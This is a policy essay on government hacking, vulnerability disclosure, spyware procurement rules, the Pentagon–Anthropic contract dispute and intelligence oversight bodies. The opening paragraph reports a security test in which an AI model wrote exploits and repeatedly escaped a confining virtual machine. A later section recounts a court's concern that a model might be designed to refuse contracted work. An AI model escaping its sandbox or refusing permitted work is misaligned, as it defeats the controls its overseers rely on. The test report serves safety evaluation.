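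But models can also produce exploits quickly. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, describes a test in which the security firm Trail of Bits had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber try to escape from a virtual machine, a simulated computer that confines the programs inside it. The model first wrote an exploit for a recently disclosed flaw that had no public exploit. On its second escape, it combined a known flaw with one that developers had fixed without giving it a public identifier. When the testers rebuilt key parts of the software from the latest source code, the model escaped again using three zero-days.

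The first two escapes matter most for the supply question. An attacker can learn from a patch what was wrong with the old version and use a model to turn that information into an exploit before everyone has updated. The backlog so gives state hackers plenty of short-lived ways into neglected routers and old servers. Fully updated phones are harder to exploit this way, because an exploit chain fails if the maker fixes any of the flaws it relies on. AI will probably make neglected systems easier for agencies to enter and the best-maintained ones harder, at least if phone makers use the models as energetically as Mozilla has.

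How easily agencies can replace a lost exploit affects what they should disclose. If the NSA can replace one in a few days, keeping any particular flaw secret adds little, and it can disclose many more. But if good phone exploits become scarce, each one becomes more valuable, and agencies will fight harder to keep the flaws that also expose the most ordinary people.

### A review that can handle thousands of flaws

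In September 2026 Healey and Daniel argued that the coming flood of flaws found by AI means the United States must change how it decides which ones to keep for offensive operations. Their title calls for "moving beyond" the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), a notable position for Daniel, who publicly explained the process as Obama's adviser. They trace the need to decide whether to keep a flaw to the NSA's own hackers, who thought some flaws were so dangerous that the software's makers should know about them.

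A rough calculation supports their diagnosis. Outside firms confirmed 6,009 of the flaws that Anthropic's models found in about a year. If the NSA found flaws at the same rate and sent them all to the VEP, the board would receive about 24 every working day. Other agencies have five business days to respond to each, so they would be reviewing about 120 at any time. The experts who could assess them properly would have little time for anything else.

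The simplest remedy would be to require agencies to report every flaw to the software's maker unless they applied to keep it secret. The board would consider only those applications, which would make its workload manageable, but maintainers who are already asking for fewer reports would receive thousands more. Agencies would have to report the most serious flaws first and include patches where they could. They would also object, with some justification, that a steady stream of reports could reveal which software they were studying.

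Permission to keep a flaw could also expire after 90 days, so that an agency would have to argue its case again each quarter instead of waiting for the present yearly review. The usual objection is that an operation may take years to build and would then depend on a quarterly vote. But the agency could ask for a renewal, and a year is a long time to rely on an estimate of r that a new model can suddenly make obsolete.

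Officials might prefer to decide by category, for instance with a single ruling that covers all flaws in a type of hospital equipment. This would save the most time, but it has the same weakness as a warrant for a loosely described group of suspects. A category such as "network devices used abroad" could include almost every router in American homes.

None of these changes would affect the purchased flaws that agencies can exempt from review. If the board became stricter about flaws that agencies find themselves, agencies would have more reason to buy flaws from vendors.

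### Executive Order 14409 and Gold Eagle

The Trump administration responded to the flood by creating an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention the VEP. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse with companies and infrastructure operators that chose to join. The clearinghouse is meant to prevent duplicate scans of the same software, find and validate flaws, decide which to fix first, and help distribute patches.

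The administration launched it in July under the name Gold Eagle. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) among its managers. The order also required the Treasury to consult the NSA when setting it up, and gave the NSA a larger role in testing models:

| Part of the order | Who decides | Must companies take part? | What is secret |
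|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse for flaws | Treasury, after consulting the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director | No | The order requires no public reporting |
| Benchmark of models' hacking ability | NSA director sets the threshold, after consulting others | No | The benchmarking process is classified |
| Government access before release, for up to 30 days | The developer | No | Confidentiality and nondisclosure terms apply |
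| Choice of partners for early access | The developer, working with the government | No | The order requires no published list |

The government can share its assessments with developers where it thinks this is appropriate. The benchmark was due on 1 August. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the White House later said it had finished the benchmark on schedule, but did not disclose its contents or reviewers.

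A June issue of *Policy Pulse* objected that the order explains how to benchmark AI-found flaws but not how they will reach defenders. The objection is slightly unfair, since the clearinghouse has to coordinate repairs and distribute patches, but the order sets no deadline for telling a software maker about a flaw. It also asks officials to look for grant money for AI that detects vulnerabilities, although Anthropic's figures show that the shortage is of people who can repair them.

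Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought that Gold Eagle, though oversold by the government, could help organisations decide what to patch first. Faegre Drinker reports doubts about whether the Treasury has the authority to coordinate everyone, and whether the main centre for handling vulnerability reports can cope with the volume. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) warns that collecting so many flaws in one place creates an obvious target for hackers. The theft of EternalBlue makes this a serious concern.

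The idea of a clearinghouse for AI dangers predates the order. In 2024 Shaun Ee, Jam Kraprayoon, Joe O'Brien and colleagues proposed "coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities". A developer or outside tester who found a dangerous capability in a model would tell a central coordinator, which would pass important reports to the agencies and companies able to respond. For example, a developer might report that its new model could break into hospital networks, and hospitals would get time to prepare before the model's public release. The aim was early warning about what a *model* can do, in hacking or in other fields such as biology.

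The administration built part of this, as two separate channels. Gold Eagle handles individual software flaws. Information about models goes through the classified benchmark and the early-access arrangement, and covers only hacking. Trusted partners may get a model early, but a hospital that is not one of them may be told nothing. The 2024 proposal allowed for both mandatory and voluntary reporting, while the 2026 scheme is entirely voluntary for developers.

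### Could an agency keep a flaw reported for repair?

Suppose a company finds a serious flaw in a common router and reports it to Gold Eagle so that someone will fix it. Nothing in the order forbids an agency that sees the report from using the flaw to hack people before it is fixed. The order also leaves agencies' existing legal authority intact and gives nobody a right to sue.

The VEP ought to provide some protection. The flaw is new to the government and not yet public, so an agency that wants to use it should submit it for review. But the board mainly decides whether to tell the maker, which makes little difference if the company has already done so. The important question is then whether the NSA may exploit the flaw during the weeks or months before users install a patch. The board can restrict how agencies use a flaw, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has done so for flaws reported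 to Gold Eagle.

An agency that uses a flaw it learned about through a repair programme still faces practical obstacles. It risks revealing where it got the information, and companies would probably stop contributing if they found out. The software's maker may also fix the flaw before an operation is ready. These obstacles are weakest for the thousands of flaws in open-source software whose maintainers are overwhelmed. An official could keep such a flaw useful by placing it low on the list of repairs, without hiding it from the maintainers, and that could look like an ordinary judgement about priorities.

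A written rule could separate the two uses. It could bar anyone who plans hacking operations from seeing Gold Eagle's reports until a patch is available, require a log of everyone who opens a report, and let an inspector compare the log with the exploits agencies later used. Officials would object that they cannot ignore a flaw that would help stop an attack. An emergency exception with a review within days would address this, as long as the inspector could see how often agencies used it.

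### When companies decide first

Officials at least have a procedure for deciding what to do with a flaw that a government hacker finds, but when an AI company finds one, the company decides first, under rules it wrote itself. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a stricter timetable than the VEP. For flaws reported from January 2027, the company aims to tell makers as soon as possible, then publish the details after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, or once a patch is out if that is sooner. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days.

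The policy allows delays for "a compelling security-related reason", which it does not define. It applies only to flaws that Anthropic discovers, so if the NSA used Mythos to find a flaw, the policy would not require anyone to report it. It also does not address whether Anthropic may tell a government about a flaw before telling the maker.

Anthropic has also acquired a large stockpile of flaws, though not for hacking. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports that had been through this check. Some of the rest are duplicates or bugs that nobody will fix, but many others are real flaws that Anthropic says it has not had the capacity to report. The company therefore probably holds more unreported flaws than Healey believed the NSA had in 2016, although many may be of little use to a spy. Until maintainers hear about a flaw, their users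 are no safer than if an agency were hiding it, and a thief could steal it from Anthropic just as from an agency.

Developers face a similar choice about the models themselves. In May Anthropic said it was withholding models like Mythos from the public because no company had strong enough safeguards to prevent serious misuse. Under OpenAI's policy, a model can reach the "Critical" threshold by finding and exploiting zero-days in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra, and that it had expanded its safeguard testing. According to a later issue of *Policy Pulse*, OpenAI rated the model Critical at the start of September, making it the first to reach that level.

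If someone else is likely to find a flaw, the agency should tell its maker. Withholding a model, by contrast, prevents less harm if rivals will soon have an equally capable one, because attackers will get the ability elsewhere, though it still gives defenders a head start. A lead of about seven months over open models, which anyone can download, is enough for Mozilla to repair a browser, but probably not for volunteers to clear a backlog of 4,460 reports. The lead may also vary, and AISI cautions that its measurements of the gap do not show how quickly open models will match more recent jumps in ability such as Mythos.

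A company that makes this decision weighs its own revenue against harm that would mostly fall on other people. The VEP has almost the same problem, but it gives the Commerce Department and Homeland Security a vote. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would replace the order's voluntary access to models with a mandatory NSA review, backed by penalties, according to Faegre Drinker. Developers would have to answer to an outside reviewer, but the NSA wants the same models for its own hacking.

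## Bans on buying spyware and how they gave way

A procurement ban can stop an agency from dealing with a spyware vendor at all, even when the vendor keeps its exploits to itself and an equities review therefore cannot cover them.

News reports often use words like "ban" and "blacklist" for two other measures as well:

| Measure | Who decides | Whom it restricts | Spyware example |
|---|---|---|---|
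| Procurement ban | President or Congress | Government agencies, as customers | Executive Order 14093, 2023 |
| Entity List | Commerce Department | Anyone who would export American goods, software or technology to the listed firm | NSO Group, 2021 |
| Financial sanctions | Treasury | Americans who would do business with the listed person, whose American assets are frozen | People tied to Intellexa, 2024 |

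The Commerce Department put NSO Group on the Entity List because foreign governments had used its spyware against officials, journalists and activists. The listing makes it hard for NSO to get American technology but does not stop American agencies from buying its Pegasus spyware. The FBI tested Pegasus in late 2020 and early 2021, according to *New York Times* reporting cited by Michigan Public.

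### Executive Order 14093, clause by clause

Biden signed the order after foreign governments had used spyware on the devices of American officials. Its central prohibition bars an agency from making "operational use" of commercial spyware if the agency determines, from credible information, that the tool poses a significant risk to the security of the US government or a significant risk of improper use by a foreign government or person. Before buying spyware, an agency must consider the same risks and read a classified assessment that the Director of National Intelligence updates every six months.

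The order defines commercial spyware as a complete software package, supplied for commercial purposes, that lets its user get into a computer remotely and without consent to take data, record sound or video, or track the computer's location. "Remotely" means over a network while someone else has the device, so the order doesn't cover a kit that unlocks a phone the police have already seized. Neal (2026), in *ICE Quietly Splurges Cash on Phone-Hacking Tech*, reported that the immigration agency ICE had set aside $96 million over five years for Cellebrite, an Israeli company whose systems extract data from phones and tablets.

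A tool may fail the order's security test if a foreign government or person has used or acquired it to break into US government computers or the devices of government staff. It may also fail if its seller keeps customers' data without permission, discloses non-public information about the US government, or is controlled by a foreign power that spies on the United States.

A tool may fail the misuse test if a foreign government has used it, or another product from the same vendor, to collect information on journalists, activists or political figures in order to intimidate them or suppress dissent. Tracking an American without proper legal authority can also be grounds for failing, as can selling to governments that the State Department's human rights reports describe as systematically repressive.

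None of these facts disqualifies a tool automatically. Officials must also consider whether the vendor knew about the risk and what it did in response, such as cancelling a customer's contract. The misuse test covers only foreign misuse, so other laws have to address whom the American agency plans to hack and whether its agents will get a warrant.

Six officials can certify that a tool passes: the Secretary of Defense, the Attorney General, the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Director of National Intelligence, and the heads of the CIA and NSA. Only the Attorney General may delegate this authority, and only to the Deputy Attorney General. The head of the agency must then explain the decision to the president's national security adviser and wait seven days before using the tool, unless the adviser clears it sooner. Agencies must also send the adviser annual reports on spyware purchases,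 but the order does not require them to publish the reports or send them to Congress.

The same six officials can waive the prohibition for up to a year if extraordinary circumstances make that necessary and no feasible alternative exists. They must notify the president within 72 hours. The text sets no limit on issuing another waiver when the first expires. But an agency that certifies a tool as safe doesn't need a waiver, so it never has to show that the circumstances are extraordinary.

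The order exempts spyware that agencies buy for testing, research or cybersecurity. It also doesn't cover tools that the government builds itself or purchases by state and local police, as Crowell & Moring's *Spy Games* (2023) points out. Leaving out government-built tools makes sense if the aim is to keep American money away from vendors that arm repressive governments, but a person whose phone is hacked is affected the same way whether the government bought the tool or built it.

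The ban covers American vendors as well as foreign ones. According to CircleID's *Biden Administration Bans Federal Agencies From Using Commercial Spyware* (2023), this was meant to avoid giving spyware companies a reason to move to the United States.

### The ICE contract with Paragon

In September 2024 ICE signed a $2 million contract with the American arm of Paragon Solutions, the maker of the spyware Graphite. ICE awarded it without competition, and the public record did not specify the product.

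The government issued a stop-work order in October so that officials could check whether the contract complied with Executive Order 14093. According to Access Now, a digital rights group, this happened one week after the contract became news. The executive order's checks are supposed to come before a purchase. Perhaps ICE had carried them out and the White House wanted a second look, but the timing suggests that publicity, more than the required procedure, prompted the review.

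AE Industrial Partners, an American private equity firm, bought Paragon in late 2024, while the contract was frozen, and Paragon merged with REDLattice, an American cybersecurity company. In early 2025 WhatsApp disclosed that users of Paragon's Graphite spyware had targeted about 90 people in various countries. Access Now says that investigations by WhatsApp and the Citizen Lab found that Italian authorities had used Graphite against at least three journalists and two people who worked for groups that rescue refugees at sea. Paragon ended its dealings with Italian government agencies that year.

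In August 2025 the Trump administration lifted the stop-work order. Access Now notes that this does not show that anyone had completed the review.

On 6 October, Representative Summer Lee and two other House Democrats wrote to the Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, asking for the legal justification, the targets and evidence of compliance with the order. On 1 December, staff of the Senate homeland security committee asked the department for a briefing, and on 12 January 2026 they asked ICE for one. Eight days later, ICE modified the Paragon contract to close it out.

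Lee got an answer nearly six months after writing. In a letter dated 1 April, ICE (2026) confirmed that its acting director, Todd Lyons, had approved the "procurement and operational use" of "cutting-edge technological tools" by its investigations branch. Lyons gave fentanyl trafficking as one reason. He wrote that he had certified "the specific tool", which he did not name, as posing no significant risk of either kind under the order.

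Two days later, Rep. Summer Lee's office complained that the department had provided none of the legal analyses, target information, policies or oversight records the lawmakers had requested (*Rep. Summer Lee, Colleagues Slam DHS Response*, 2026).

Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, wrote to Lyons's successor on 23 July. In the letter, which the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2026) published, Peters said that staff had still received no substantive response to either request for a briefing. He set a deadline of 7 August for answers to 11 questions, including whether the department had used Graphite inside the United States, how many Americans it had targeted, whether ICE checked the vendor's software updates, and what it had reported to the national security adviser.

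### What the documents establish

The contract and the letters leave a good deal open:

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ICE had a contract with Paragon | Federal procurement records | Documented |
| ICE's head approved and certified a spyware tool | Lyons's letter | Documented |
| The tool was Graphite | Lyons was answering a letter about Paragon's spyware | Inferred |
| Agents used Graphite on somebody's phone | Lyons approved operational use but described no operation | Not established |
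| ICE can still use Graphite | The contract is closed, and the department has not answered directly | Unknown |

Press accounts were more definite than the letter itself. CyberScoop's *House Dems decry confirmed ICE usage of Paragon spyware* (2026) treated the letter as confirmation but noted that Lyons had not named Paragon. NPR's *ICE acknowledges it is using powerful spyware* (2026) called the letter the first indication that ICE was using Graphite. Access Now went further and wrote that ICE had told Congress it had used Paragon's tools in drug trafficking cases. A month later, NPR's longer report for Michigan Public called it an open question whether ICE had ever used Graphite.

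That is the safer reading, because Lyons wrote that any use "will comply" with the Constitution, which could describe a tool agents were already using or one they had yet to try. It is reasonable to infer that he meant Graphite, since he was answering a question about Paragon and did not deny it. But ICE had closed the contract ten weeks earlier. Its access may have ended then, or the service may have moved to another contract.

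Lyons also lacked the authority to certify the tool. He wrote "I certified", but the head of ICE is not one of the six officials the order allows to do so. For Homeland Security, the order gives that duty to the Secretary and forbids delegation. The Secretary may have signed a separate certification that Lyons did not mention. If not, the approval did not follow the order. Nobody outside the government can sue over this, because the order expressly creates no enforceable rights.

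### Other restrictions loosen

In December 2025 the US Treasury lifted its sanctions on three senior figures tied to Intellexa, the maker of Predator. Two months later, a Greek court convicted one of them over Predator abuses in Greece.

NSO Group has sought similar relief. Michigan Public reports that the company has spent close to $8 million lobbying the US government since 2020, and its main goal is thought to be removal from the Entity List. The Biden White House had warned American companies against buying NSO, but in late 2025 NSO announced that American investors had acquired it. The status of the sale was unclear in May 2026. NSO also appointed David Friedman, President Trump's former bankruptcy lawyer and ambassador to Israel, as chairman.

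In November 2026 the United States backed the voluntary Pall Mall guidelines for the industry, but an advocate at the Business and Human Rights Centre told Starks that states should attach binding conditions to public procurement.

### How a ban can fail while it stays in force

Executive Order 14093 was still in force when Lyons wrote his letter, and he cited it as proof that ICE had acted properly. Trump could have revoked the order with a signature, but a new administration did not need to change the text to get a different result, because what the order prohibits depends on what officials consider a "significant" risk.

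ICE could defend its decision. Paragon had an American owner by then and had cut off its Italian customers, which the order tells officials to take into account. But the department that wanted the tool also judged whether it was safe, which gave it an incentive to approve it. The department published no reasons for its decision.

Access Now wants Congress to write the order into law and the department's inspector general to verify compliance before any spyware contract goes ahead. A statute would stop a president from revoking the ban without Congress. The inspector general's check would do more to prevent what happened here, since a statute that let the department certify its own purchases would probably have produced the same result.

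Paragon's sale to new owners removed any concern about foreign control, but it should not have erased the record of misuse. The order covers anyone who owns, resells or rebrands spyware, so its drafters had clearly considered vendors that change their names, but tracking the product itself is harder. When NPR asked about Graphite, the department said it had not "entered another contract with Paragon Solutions, Inc." That would be true even if ICE now bought Graphite from REDLattice, though NPR found no evidence of such a contract in federal procurement records.

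ICE could also get the tool through a contractor that bundles it with other services. The order covers spyware sold indirectly and bars agencies from having a third party use a prohibited tool for them, so this would not be a legal loophole. But a journalist who searched the records for "Paragon" would find nothing. Resellers in Mexico similarly used vague contracts to hide purchases of Pegasus.

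### The case that the ban worked

The order still delayed a purchase by about ten months, under a government that wanted ICE to have good tools. Without the order, the government would have had no obvious reason to stop work on a lawful $2 million contract. Agencies may also have dropped other purchases before signing. Outsiders cannot count those, just as they cannot count the warrant applications that police never send to a judge.

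The order and related measures seem to have affected vendors too. NSO has spent about four times the value of the ICE contract on lobbying, which suggests how much a vendor will pay for a chance at American business. NSO has also told a court that it is "reasonably foreseeable" that an American agency will use Pegasus. Paragon's break with Italy is the kind of step the order was meant to encourage, although no public evidence shows that the order was the reason.

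The market moved only partly in the direction Biden's officials wanted. They tried to remove the advantage of becoming an American company, but Paragon now has an American owner and NSO says it does too. American investors also became the largest group in the Atlantic Council's sample of the spyware trade. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told NPR that American pressure on the industry had reached a "high-water mark" under Biden and was eroding. Vendors have a reason to turn away abusive customers only while they expect somebody in Washington to check. If a certification without published reasons is enough, hiring a well-connected chairman may be cheaper for a vendor than giving up those customers.

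### Purchasing rules for AI

The closest AI equivalent of the spyware ban is a recommendation to bar Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The Republican chairs of two House committees made it in November 2026. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that they consider the models a security risk and expect removing them later to take years.

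This resembles the security test in Executive Order 14093, but the resale problem would be worse. A software company can build a product on a Chinese model and sell it to an agency that never learns which model it uses. The chairs cite the maker of the coding tool Cursor as one American company that uses such models. A ban would also give the US government little influence over the Chinese developers. NSO wants American contracts and might change its behaviour to get them, but a laboratory that gives its model away has no such contracts to lose.

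The Trump administration's own purchasing policy is mainly about getting AI into use. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set out rules for the departments that handle defence, intelligence and homeland security. It rescinded and replaced a Biden-era memorandum on the same subject, a step Trump had not needed to take with the spyware order. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from prioritising governance to prioritising speed of adoption.

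The memorandum restricts vendors in a way that the spyware order did not. According to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to government agencies, no vendor may be able to disable, degrade or modify a system in the field without federal knowledge and approval. That is sensible, since no army wants a supplier to switch off its software during an operation. But Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) adds that agency heads must end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy. A vendor could therefore lose its contracts over a refusal that conflicts with policy, whereas the spyware order counted a vendor's refusal to serve certain customers in its favour.

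The memorandum also prohibits using AI for unlawful surveillance. But the Electronic Privacy Information Center wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

### The dispute over Anthropic's terms

By the time of the memorandum, the Pentagon was already in court over a vendor's restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans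 and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

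The department objected to a supplier setting limits that Congress had not. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the military. A senior official, Emil Michael, later told the court that Anthropic had expected the department to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. The department's position has a serious democratic argument behind it, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. But the department was resisting a written limit on spying on those voters, and an "all lawful uses" standard protects them only as far as the law does.

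On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on them. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted in an earlier ruling that the government had never before applied the label to a domestic company.

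Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. In August the California court held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that Hegseth had no authority to extend the boycott to all of a contractor's business. It also said the department was free to choose another vendor. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the contract allowed.

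The rulings disagree less about the technology than they seem to. The California court found that Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The appeals court was concerned about the next version, into which the company can still train its preferences. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

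The California court found that Anthropic's restrictions were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them technically or see what the military typed into Claude, so it had to trust the department to obey them, much as Congress has to trust ICE's account of its own spyware.

### When the state needs the vendor

A buyer's threat to walk away works if the vendor would lose more than the buyer. The US government has this advantage over spyware vendors. ICE is a small customer, but American approval is very valuable to a company like NSO, and federal agents can investigate drug traffickers in other ways. The government could probably have demanded that Paragon publish its list of customers, but no official wanted to use that leverage.

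The Pentagon's position with Anthropic was more awkward. Hegseth told the company that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and he considered declaring it essential to national security days before he called it a threat. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, which the NSA had reportedly begun deploying. The California judge took this as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. It also shows that boycotting a supplier is hard when its next product may be the best available.

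The government's leverage came mainly from its other suppliers. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, far more than its Pentagon agreement. Much of that threat depended on Hegseth's order to military contractors. The government's lawyers later retreated from the order, telling the courts that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

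Competition also makes it harder for any one AI company to keep its restrictions on government use. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. If one company forbids mass surveillance and its rival accepts all lawful uses, the state can buy from the rival. A vendor's restriction therefore protects the public only if every capable vendor insists on it or Congress makes it law.

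The same competition should make a procurement ban easier to keep. An agency that can choose among four good models loses little by giving up one that fails a safety test. Once an agency has built its systems around a single model, the official who must certify it will be under heavy pressure to approve it. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that the June memorandum calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies. If Congress wants purchasing rules that agencies will follow, it would do better to write them before those partnerships make particular vendors hard to replace.

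## Oversight bodies and the powers they need

Executive Order 14093 let officials certify their own department's spyware without approval from anyone outside the executive branch. To provide an outside check, an oversight body most needs access to the agency's systems, technical skill, the power to stop an operation or order deletion, independence from the executive, and the ability to give the target a remedy.

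Democracies use six main kinds of oversight body. Judicial commissioners are judges who approve warrants and, in Britain, also run an inspectorate. Expert review bodies study whole surveillance programmes and recommend changes. Tribunals are specialised courts that hear complaints. Parliamentary committees question the agencies, often in secret. Inspectors general audit a department from inside the executive branch. Data protection authorities enforce privacy law against companies and public bodies, though they often have little power over national security work.

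| Body | Access to systems | Technical skill | Power to stop or order deletion | Independence from the executive | Remedy for the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial commissioners (UK) | Broad, by law | Inspectors and an expert panel | Can refuse warrants, and order deletion after refusing an urgent one | Judges, but the Home Office funds their office | Can tell a victim about a serious error |
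| Expert review body (US privacy board) | Agency records, including secret ones | Depends on members and staff | None | President has dismissed members | None |
| Tribunal (UK) | Can demand evidence in a case | Mostly legal | Can cancel warrants and order deletion | Judges and senior lawyers | Can award compensation |
| Parliamentary committee (Italy) | Can question officials and visit agencies | Small staff | None | Legislators, half from governing parties | None directly |
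| Inspectors general (US) | Their own department's records | Auditors, some technical staff | None | President can dismiss them | None directly |
| Data protection authorities (EU) | Good for companies, poor for spy agencies | Varies by country | Can order deletion within their remit | Strong under EU law | Can act on complaints |

The British tribunal has the strongest remedies, but it mostly acts only when somebody complains. In December 2024 it ruled that police had unlawfully spied on two journalists in Northern Ireland, Trevor Birney and Barry McCaffrey, and awarded them £4,000 each. Police had arrested both men in 2018, which gave them a reason to suspect surveillance. Without such a reason, someone whose phone the state secretly hacks is unlikely to complain.

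Data protection authorities can usually act against a vendor more easily than against a spy agency. Greece's authority fined Intellexa €50,000 in January 2023 for failing to cooperate with its inquiry, a small penalty for a company that sells surveillance systems to governments.

### What British inspectors missed

IPCO, the British commissioners' office, has the broadest mix of powers in the table. Its judges give the second approval in the double lock, and its inspectors later check how agencies used their warrants. The Investigatory Powers Act requires agencies to give the office the documents it needs and access to their systems.

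The office also has outside technical help. IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel* describes a group that advises the Commissioner on scientific and technical questions, often in secret. The Commissioner does not have to follow its advice. In 2021 the panel wrote a short explanation of cloud storage and a document on controlling how data move within and between organisations. It has since published guidance on judging AI models. Its members register their interests on IPCO's website, which is a sensible precaution because outside experts may have ties to the industry.

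A case at MI5 shows why inspectors need that help. In 2019 MI5 told the Commissioner that it had not properly controlled the copying, storage and deletion of material obtained under warrants. The Commissioner concluded that MI5 had handled the data unlawfully and scrutinised its later warrant applications more closely. In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal held that MI5 had kept some data unlawfully between late 2014 and 2019. It also found that MI5 had failed to report serious problems it knew about. The tribunal declined to cancel the warrants or order MI5 to destroy the data because doing so would have harmed national security.

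Inspectors had visited MI5 throughout that period and had the right to ask about its storage systems, but they learned of the problem only when the agency described it to them. A right of access is much less useful if inspectors don't know which servers to examine.

### The American board without a quorum

No American body combines approval and inspection as IPCO does. The nearest expert body is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviews counterterrorism programmes, so ICE's use of spyware against drug traffickers would mostly fall outside its remit.

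The board cannot stop a programme, but it has persuaded Congress to end one. In January 2014 it reported that the NSA's mass collection of Americans' phone records lacked a sound legal basis, and that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the programme in 2015. In a court brief on the Brennan Center's website, members of Congress call the board indispensable to their own oversight of surveillance. However, the board began its review only after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the programme's existence.

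The board has five seats and needs three members to conduct oversight business, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). In January 2025 President Trump dismissed two Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. The chair also left, so only one member, a Republican, remained. The Record reported that the board could then not open or close projects, though its staff could continue work members had already approved.

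LeBlanc and Felten sued, alleging that the "sole purpose" of the dismissals was to deny the board a quorum (complaint quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). A district judge ruled for them in May 2025, but the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling while the government appealed. It reasoned that board members are principal officers because they report only to the president, and that the president can generally dismiss such officers at will. Yet Congress had placed nobody between the members and the president in order to insulate the board.

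In October 2025 the appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar one about the Federal Trade Commission (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). The Supreme Court (2026) ruled for Trump on 29 June 2026. Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits* says the ruling gives presidents unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies. The privacy board's case still appeared to be open on 13 November, when James (2026) published *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. There is no public sign that the board has regained a quorum.

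If the ruling applies as broadly as Law360 suggests, Congress will struggle to create any executive-branch oversight body whose members the president cannot fire. It could give the job to its own audit office, the Government Accountability Office, which sits outside the executive branch. But the Supreme Court held in 1986 that Congress cannot give executive powers to an official whom Congress can remove. The office could therefore read files and publish findings, but it probably could not order an agency to stop hacking. Judges can give that order, and the president cannot fire them, but they need a case or a warrant application before they can act.

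### Italy checks the logs

In January 2025, WhatsApp warned roughly 90 people about Graphite, several of them Italian. Copasir, the Italian parliament's intelligence committee, investigated and published its report that June. By law, half the committee's members come from the governing parties and half from the opposition, and an opposition member chairs it.

Copasir found that Italy's foreign and domestic intelligence agencies had both used Graphite. It confirmed that they had monitored Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, who worked for a group that rescues migrants at sea, and considered the surveillance lawfully authorised. It found no evidence that the agencies had hacked Francesco Cancellato, the editor of the news site Fanpage, who had also received WhatsApp's warning.

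The committee questioned officials, and its representatives also visited both agencies and examined Graphite's records. According to the report, operators had to log in by name, every use left an entry, and an agency could not delete entries by itself. These safeguards are close to what an overseer would want from any intrusion tool.

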